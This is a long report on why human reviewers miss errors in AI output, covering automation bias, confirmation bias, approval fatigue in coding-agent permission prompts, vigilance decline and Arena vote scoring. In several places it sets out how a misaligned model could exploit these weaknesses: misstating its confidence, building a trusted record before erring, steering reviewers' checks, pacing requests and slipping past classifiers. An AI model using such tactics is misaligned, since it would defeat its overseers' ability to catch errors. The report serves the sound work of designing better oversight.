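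Participants paid some attention to the reasoning. When a false explanation did not logically support its label, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it did, which roughly cancels the increase the explanations had caused. A similar difference for true headlines could have been due to chance. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a false explanation.

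### Whether expressed doubt protects readers

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take a statement without a hedge as a confident one. If confident wording makes people too trusting, one remedy is to have models state their uncertainty in words or numbers, which the paper suggests could help people decide when to rely on them.

Several experiments besides the one on matched wording support this idea. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. The paper also cites work in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

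Their own results are less encouraging. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of three displays of uncertainty: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words that grew darker as uncertainty rose. Participants could search the web and open links to check the answers.

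Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check outside sources less, although those were the most likely way to expose a wrong answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading result is consistent with people becoming more lenient, since half of the AI's answers were wrong and accepting more of them indiscriminately would not improve accuracy.

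Marking words as doubtful surprisingly increased agreement, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safer by comparison, so that a mostly unshaded answer seemed mostly checked. If so, the shading worked rather like the highlights in the student experiment, although it was meant to do the opposite. However, the three displays differed in format as well as detail, and their figures came from different methods, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

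The quality of the uncertainty estimates may explain why this experiment and the one on matched wording disagree. Steyvers and colleagues tied the wording to an internal figure that ranked a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select their estimates for quality, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. Warnings based on such estimates can appear in the wrong places, where they do not help readers.

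Models' statements of confidence have been unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, cites research showing that they hedge little because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. It also cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are now old, but a newer model with better-calibrated confidence could still deliberately misstate it. Removing confidence wording before review would keep such misstatements from reviewers, but would also remove honest warnings.

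## Teachers and doctors checking flawed work

Most people in the experiments on wording and highlights judged work on subjects they knew little about. Experts should find more errors when they check work in their own field, and much of the case for human oversight depends on that. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this expectation with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

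Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise in the teacher's own field, a list of which parts the student had got right, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The student had either four parts right and deserved an 8, or one part right and deserved a 2, so the proposed score was always wrong. About half of the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had proposed the score, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

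The researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 in place has a gap of 3 points, and one who corrected it fully has a gap of 0.

| Proposed score of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
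| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger (0.30 points on top of 1.38). This estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county, age and usual leniency. Without these adjustments, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

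When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, although an analysis of both cases together found a significant difference between them. Many teachers did not return to the fair grade when the AI score was lenient, since the average gap was 1.81 points, although Goulas and colleagues describe teachers as overriding such scores and doing so. Under both labels, the gap was larger for lenient scores than for harsh ones, perhaps because teachers dislike giving a 2 when a 5 has been proposed, regardless of who proposed it.

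The AI label explains only a small part of the remaining error. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh score were still 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, even with the evidence listed in front of them. The proposed score probably pulled their own grades towards it, an effect called anchoring. But no group graded the work without a proposed score, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about what the answers were worth.

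The experiment also had no group that saw a correct proposed score, so it cannot show whether the AI label made teachers more willing to accept any harsh score or less able to tell a wrong score from a correct one.

### Whether strictness looks like competence

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had proposed the score on ability, understanding, fairness, good intent and responsibility, from −5 to +5. They generally rated the AI lower than a colleague, and when the score was lenient, the gap was around 2 points on several scales. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) that teachers deferred to the AI's harsh scores more than to a colleague's, even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable, and most did not want to use it.

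Her explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI as competence and give it no such credit for being lenient. A statistical analysis of the ratings seems to support this. It attributes 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately from ratings that overlap.)

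Goulas and colleagues say the AI label increased the gap because teachers thought the AI more able than a colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both cases, which is a serious problem for their analysis. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left a harsh score in place might have rated its source more favorably to justify the decision. The idea that people take strictness as a sign of competence is therefore only a plausible guess. An experiment could test it by varying how strict an AI grader appears before people see its scores.

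The effect for harsh scores was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities and those confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. Atlassian likewise found that polish affected younger workers most. However, the margins of error for some of the teacher groups overlap, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

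If the effect is real, tests of reviewers should include AI verdicts that are too harsh. The errors planted in these tests are usually bad work that looks good. But an AI that checks other people's code or applications can also do harm by condemning good work, and reviewers may examine that kind of error less closely.

### When a human name misleads

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States judged the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. Depending on their group, participants read that the author was a person, an AI, a person with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or read nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

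| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Person | 3.35 |
| Person with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, about 3.8 on average. People who thought an AI had written the comments rated sound ones about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones, while those who thought a person had written them rated sound ones only about 0.5 points higher. This looks like a reduced ability to tell the two apart, because greater leniency should have raised the ratings of sound comments too. The two groups who thought the author was mainly human also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28, but were just as confident in their judgments.

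The human label made people less careful than no label did, while the AI label did not make them more careful. Three AI models that judged the same comments gave similar ratings whatever the label, which might be one advantage of using them as additional reviewers.

An effect of nearly a full point on a five-point scale is very large for a line about authorship, and other research gives reason for caution. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policy with different labels. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert, and that most participants believed the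 label. But these participants read messages and gave their opinions, while Nahar and colleagues asked theirs to judge logic.

The grading and fallacy experiments conflict less than they appear to. Someone who accepts a fallacy is being too generous to the work. In the grading experiment, the AI label did not make teachers more likely to accept scores that were too generous, and if anything the averages went slightly the other way. The label increased teachers' deference only when scores were too harsh, and the comments in the fallacy experiment had no equivalent of a harsh score.

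The difference between scores and comments could also matter. Nahar and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people often judged writing and news more harshly when AI was involved, whereas people making decisions may rely on AI or even prefer it, particularly when they think it is more capable. A machine might plausibly score work more consistently than a tired colleague, but people may expect a human to be better at writing a comment, which is a form of argument. On this view, reviewers check less carefully when the source seems suited to the task. The teachers' low ratings of the AI don't fit this explanation well, unless people act on an impression they would reject if asked.

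A third possibility is that the colleague's name, not the AI's, changed the teachers' behaviour. They may have found it easier to imagine a colleague making a slip or being unfair to a student, and so corrected the score more. The experiment had no unlabelled group to rule this out. The fallacy experiment did have such a group, which considerably changed the interpretation of its results.

Reviewers in AI control usually know that a model produced the work, but AI output often reaches its next reader under the name of the employee who requested it. The fallacy experiment suggests that readers could then check it less well, even when they know the employee had AI assistance. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label would not solve this, because it gives no information about the author.

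### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to side with a machine against the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The bias can arise because people think the machine is more likely to be right than they are, or because accepting its answer saves them the work of looking for themselves. A heavy mental workload makes it worse.

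The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system, appeared beside each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
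|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have helped with the other images. Comparing them with radiologists who saw no suggestion would be fairer. The experiment also had no group that believed the suggestions came from a colleague, so it cannot separate automation bias from deference to any adviser, as the grading experiment could.

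Some evidence from medicine shows that doctors can underuse AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them than without. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own, so if both were based on the same shadow on a scan, they counted that shadow as two separate pieces of evidence. People can therefore undervalue an AI's advice in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them.

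The radiologists in Dratsch's study may have been so trusting partly because the AI had given them ten correct suggestions in a row. A misaligned model could build a much longer record of honest work before introducing an error.

Doctors can also stick with an AI's judgment as evidence against it accumulates. DHInsights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors saw an AI's classification of how sensitive patients were to a treatment, then saw evidence about who recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not realize it was ineffective. They were no better at noticing the AI's mistakes than people without medical training had been in an earlier experiment.

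Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and override the systems' output and remain aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Physicians and drafted messages

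Reviewers can also miss errors when they have no suggested score or diagnosis to agree with. In 2025, Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

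The task resembles much ordinary review of AI output, in which a busy expert receives a fluent draft and must decide whether to send it. The drafts were not designed to persuade the physicians, so the high miss rate gives an idea of how much experts can overlook even without manipulation. It does not show that AI drafting caused the misses, because physicians might overlook just as much in a colleague's draft. These rates also don't measure how often physicians changed drafts that were already correct.

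The similar rates for errors and omissions are surprising, given how many of the omissions in Litvak's papers and Atlassian's proposal went unnoticed. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers were much worse at detecting omissions than errors. They took notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some and added or altered one in others, and asked AI models to score each note against the transcript. Eight versions of the AI reviewer scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

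Changing the instructions helped little. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete notes. The best of the original scoring designs flagged only 8% of the notes with omissions, at a similar false alarm rate.

A list of this kind might also help human reviewers, because it replaces a vague search for gaps with specific checks. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions, but their task differed too much from that of Biro's physicians for a direct comparison. The grading experiment suggests that lists have limits, because the teachers had one that determined the correct grade and still left much of the error in place.

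### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and to discount information that does not. It applies to any belief, whereas automation bias is specific to machines, but automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. A reviewer may assume that the AI is right because it usually is, and then check its answer in a way that mostly finds support for it.

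In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for this in two experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI models that know more than they do. The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

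In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the model's original answers. In 72 cases, participants chose the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that could deceive competently.

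Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final judgment. They earned $17.50 per question, and later participants could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

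After this research, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, again slightly less often than the model. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a reviewer who verifies most of them may feel reassured without testing the step that is wrong.

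Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, but it's also possible that a quick search turns up misleading information on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In that case, even an unbiased person might have become more confident in the wrong answer. People who did the same research without seeing the model's answer would be a good comparison group, but Recchia and colleagues recruited only ten, too few to settle the matter.

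Those ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. With so few people this could be chance, but it would be consistent with the AI's answers pulling both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own accuracy. If so, an organisation would gain little from assigning its best reviewers to check the model, unless they could do some of the work before seeing its answer.

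Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The lists did not help, and in the first wave the people who had them did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A reviewer who follows such a list checks what the model suggests, so a deceptive model could steer the reviewer away from its errors.

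An organisation can change the order in which reviewers see the evidence and the model's conclusion without altering the output. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier proposals to delay the AI's answer until people have seen the other information. Asking reviewers for a first guess is probably not enough, because participants in both experiments gave one before seeing the AI's answer and still moved towards it. However, they had not yet done any research, so they had little reason to stand by their guess. A delay would also help less when reviewers can predict the model's answer, such as when they must judge whether a model's claim to be aligned is true.

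## Approval requests that arrive in a long stream

People who supervise an AI agent often decide in seconds, many times a day, whereas the freelancers in Recchia's second experiment spent about 20 minutes checking each answer. A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of clicking "approve". This approval fatigue depends on the number and timing of requests, so users could approve a harmful one even if it isn't polished or confidently worded.

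### A dangerous command among harmless ones

The most direct measurement of approval fatigue is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent. Anthropic, which also makes the Claude models behind the agent, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

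Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
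| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after the classifier, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

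These usage figures are weaker evidence than the experiment. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach.

### How far to trust the result

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so some may have approved commands that they would have blocked on their own computers. Anthropic also has evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This evidence is harder to interpret because the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

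Anthropic also does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. Suppose, for illustration, that early in a session they blocked 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts. Blocking 17% of dangerous ones would then give a d′ of 0.93. If they still blocked 3% of harmless commands after 50 prompts, their d′ would have fallen to 0.24, which is close to guessing. If they blocked only 0.5%, their d′ would be unchanged and they would just have become more willing to approve commands. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that such cases are difficult to tell apart because a false-alarm rate that starts close to zero can hardly fall any further.

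The decline over a session may have another cause. Anthropic does not say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If some testers reached 50 prompts because they had been clicking quickly from the start, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than changes in their behavior during a session.

Anthropic published the study to justify its plan to make the classifier the default for many users. The classifier did less well in the company's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic said then that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment is good evidence that people click through prompts in routine work, but it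 provides little evidence about reviewers whose job is to look for sabotage.

### Vigilance decline

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since 1948, when Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and detected fewer of them as time went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes reduced the decline markedly. The decline can begin much sooner, as in a task Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, where people watch for images that stay on the screen slightly too long and performance drops within three minutes.

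Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, whereas another team found that they became less able to detect one. Some researchers thought pace explained the difference, with slow events mainly affecting people's willingness to report a signal and fast ones also reducing their ability to detect it. But when Broadbent and Gregory later showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, they still found no fall in d′, a measure of the ability to detect signals.

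Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that people stop looking. Someone who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones, and that pattern is hard to distinguish from a stricter standard for reporting combined with lower sensitivity. This could easily happen with permission prompts. If every tester who read the dangerous command recognised it, only about one in seven read it, and after 50 prompts about one in twenty did. In that case, teaching people to recognise dangerous commands would not help much.

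The comparison with vigilance tasks is limited because an observer can miss a brief signal during a momentary lapse of attention, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Visual search experiments are closer to approval review in this respect.

### The prevalence effect

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In the classic experiment, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults who searched for tools among other objects (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

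| Share of images with a target | Missed, 2005 experiment | Missed, 2007, no corrections | Missed, 2007, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | – | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (2005) or 2% (2007) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the button for "no target". Answers before a miss were also faster than those before a successful detection. The experiment was small, and the explanation applies only to quick decisions. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty button presses are unlikely to cause many of their errors. People who click through permission prompts probably work more like the laboratory participants.

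Experts show the effect too, even when they work slowly. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists may also have tried harder in the later session if they knew it was a test.

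Rarity can affect how often people miss items, even when the items appear far less often than in most experiments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

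The effect seems to depend on whether people know that targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two experiments comparing searches in which 80% or 20% of images contained a target. The 106 people who got feedback after every answer missed more targets when targets were rarer. For the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms, perhaps because they suspected that they were overlooking targets. Fleck and Mitroff's participants also got no feedback, but they read on the screen how common targets would be. A developer may never learn that a particular command was dangerous, but after weeks without an accident will probably assume that dangerous commands are rare.

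### When checking pays

Paying less attention to requests that are nearly always harmless can be a sensible use of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when, using the example of a financial brief drafted by AI. The brief contains nine figures, and looking one up takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. If a wrong figure reaches the client, putting it right takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Let q be the chance that the brief contains an error. Skipping the check then costs 600q minutes on average, and a full check pays if

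600q > 27, or q > 27/600 = 4.5%

This assumes that a full check finds every error. If a reviewer finds only half of them, checking saves half as much and is worthwhile only when q is above 9%. Checking poorly therefore makes checking less worthwhile, which may be part of why people stop.

Lijo also models a reviewer who can stop partway. Each further minute is less likely to turn up an error, and the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and missing one loses 600 minutes. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, but less than a minute if 1% are. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more reliable AI model saves the reviewer time, but it does not reduce the errors that get through until it is so reliable that checking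 is no longer worthwhile.

In one experiment, how much an AI reviewer checked depended heavily on its belief about q. Lijo gave the reviewer these costs and an error rate for the model that had drafted the briefs. When the stated rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of the briefs. At 10% and above, it checked every figure. In another test, the true rate was 30%, but the reviewer was told it was 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure.

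A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified did not fix this. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was a single AI model using costs written into its instructions, so people might respond differently. But a busy manager could reasonably make the same calculation.

Lijo calculates that a reviewer would need to fully check about 67 briefs in a row without finding an error to justify skipping checks at the 4.5% threshold. If the true error rate were 4.5%, a run that long would happen by luck only about 5% of the time. In general, the number of briefs needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold.

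Permission prompts are worth reading at much lower error rates. Suppose that reading a command properly takes 10 seconds and that wrongly approving a dangerous one destroys 100 hours of work. Reading every command is then worthwhile even if only one in 36,000 is dangerous, and by the same rule, a reviewer would need to see more than 100,000 safe commands to justify stopping. But if one in 36,000 is dangerous, a person who answers 100 prompts a day would go about a year, on average, before reading one made a difference. That person would conclude from daily experience that reading prompts is a waste of time, even though it is worthwhile over the long run.

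The calculation also assumes that errors will continue at their past rate, which may not hold for a misaligned model that chooses when to make them.

### The effort of rejecting

An approval system can also make rejecting more work than approving. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people, who each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

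That extra step led people to accept more of the wrong figures. They also flagged fewer of the right ones, so they had become more lenient rather than worse at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. One correct figure looked wrong to most participants, so leniency would have helped them judge it correctly.

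The effect was small, but the task involved only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues suggest that typing corrections might become more of a burden in a longer task. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10% of participants. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms.

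It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly adjust their checking to a model's record, as Lijo's reviewer did when told the record. But three figures are a very short record, and participants did not find out whether their answers were correct.

Approving a coding agent's command takes one click, but rejecting it may require explaining what the agent should do instead. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the AI's suggestions and another correct them. A coding agent can often make the correction itself. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If reviewers could also reject a command and leave the agent to find an alternative, they would have less reason to approve a doubtful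 one.

### Changing the stream

The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often. In Anthropic's system, the agent can read any file and edit files in its project without approval, and a classifier checks riskier actions. The system returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Filtering can also make dangerous requests a larger share of those that people see. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person reviews only the actions the classifier flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real dangerous ones. At those rates, the person would see about 40 harmless requests and 8 dangerous ones. Roughly one request in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand without the filter.

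The drawback is that nobody sees the other two dangerous actions. A misaligned model would then gain more by getting past the classifier than by wearing out the reviewer, so a company would still need people to check a sample of the actions the classifier allows.

Reviewing whole plans also reduces the number of decisions and lets people see the combined effect of steps that are harmless individually. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans, although Anthropic has not tested whether they notice dangerous ones. The agent writes the plan, so polish and confident wording can again lead reviewers to miss errors. The agent can also depart from an approved plan, so something has to compare its later actions with that plan.

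Vigilance research supports breaks and limits on session length, and the drop in the testers' detection rate from 17% to 5% suggests that the limits should count prompts as well as hours. But even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so ending every session before the fiftieth prompt would still leave most of them undetected.

Planted errors might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. Airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a similar method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in two sets of 250 ordinary images, with a T in 10% of them. The researchers added 50 images, each followed by feedback, to one of the sets. For some students all 50 contained a T, and for the others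 half did. Both versions improved detection in that set's ordinary images without increasing false alarms.

Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. This is a serious limitation if a misaligned model chooses errors that nobody has thought to plant. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets reduced misses but raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

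Control over pace is the part of the design most relevant to a misaligned model. If each request appears as soon as the agent makes it, the agent controls how many requests the reviewer sees and when. A system could instead hold requests in a queue until the reviewer is ready, limit how many appear in one sitting, and vary their order where the work allows. The agent would then have less influence over whether the reviewer was tired when an important request arrived.

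Reviewers who set their own pace may still answer too quickly, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before they respond has not removed the prevalence effect. The key that let participants correct a response worked better, which suggests holding an approved command for a few seconds so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This would help a reviewer who read the command but clicked too soon, but not one who approved it without reading it.

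## What millions of chatbot votes reward

Experiments on reviewers seldom involve more than a few thousand people, but public votes on chatbot answers provide evidence on a much larger scale. By April 2025, users of the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had cast more than 3 million votes, according to LMArena, the company that runs it. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

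Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the resulting leaderboard one of the most influential for language models and notes that people now use its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to learn what wins votes. Anything that wins votes without improving the answer could also help a misaligned model.

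### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. Each chatbot has a strength, β, and the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A beats B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats C equally often, the differences add and the odds multiply, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 that A beats C. With hundreds of chatbots, a logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then rescale the strengths so that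 a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

Giving each chatbot a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Voters comparing near-copies have only a few differences to judge, which may make their choices more consistent. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

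### Adding style to the formula

A plain Bradley-Terry score gives a chatbot credit for everything that wins votes, including its formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group then behind the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens (words or parts of words), number of headers, number of list items, or number of bold passages. Each γ, called a style coefficient, is the weight of that feature in the vote. For a feature with the value f_A in one answer and f_B in the other,

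z = standardised value of (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

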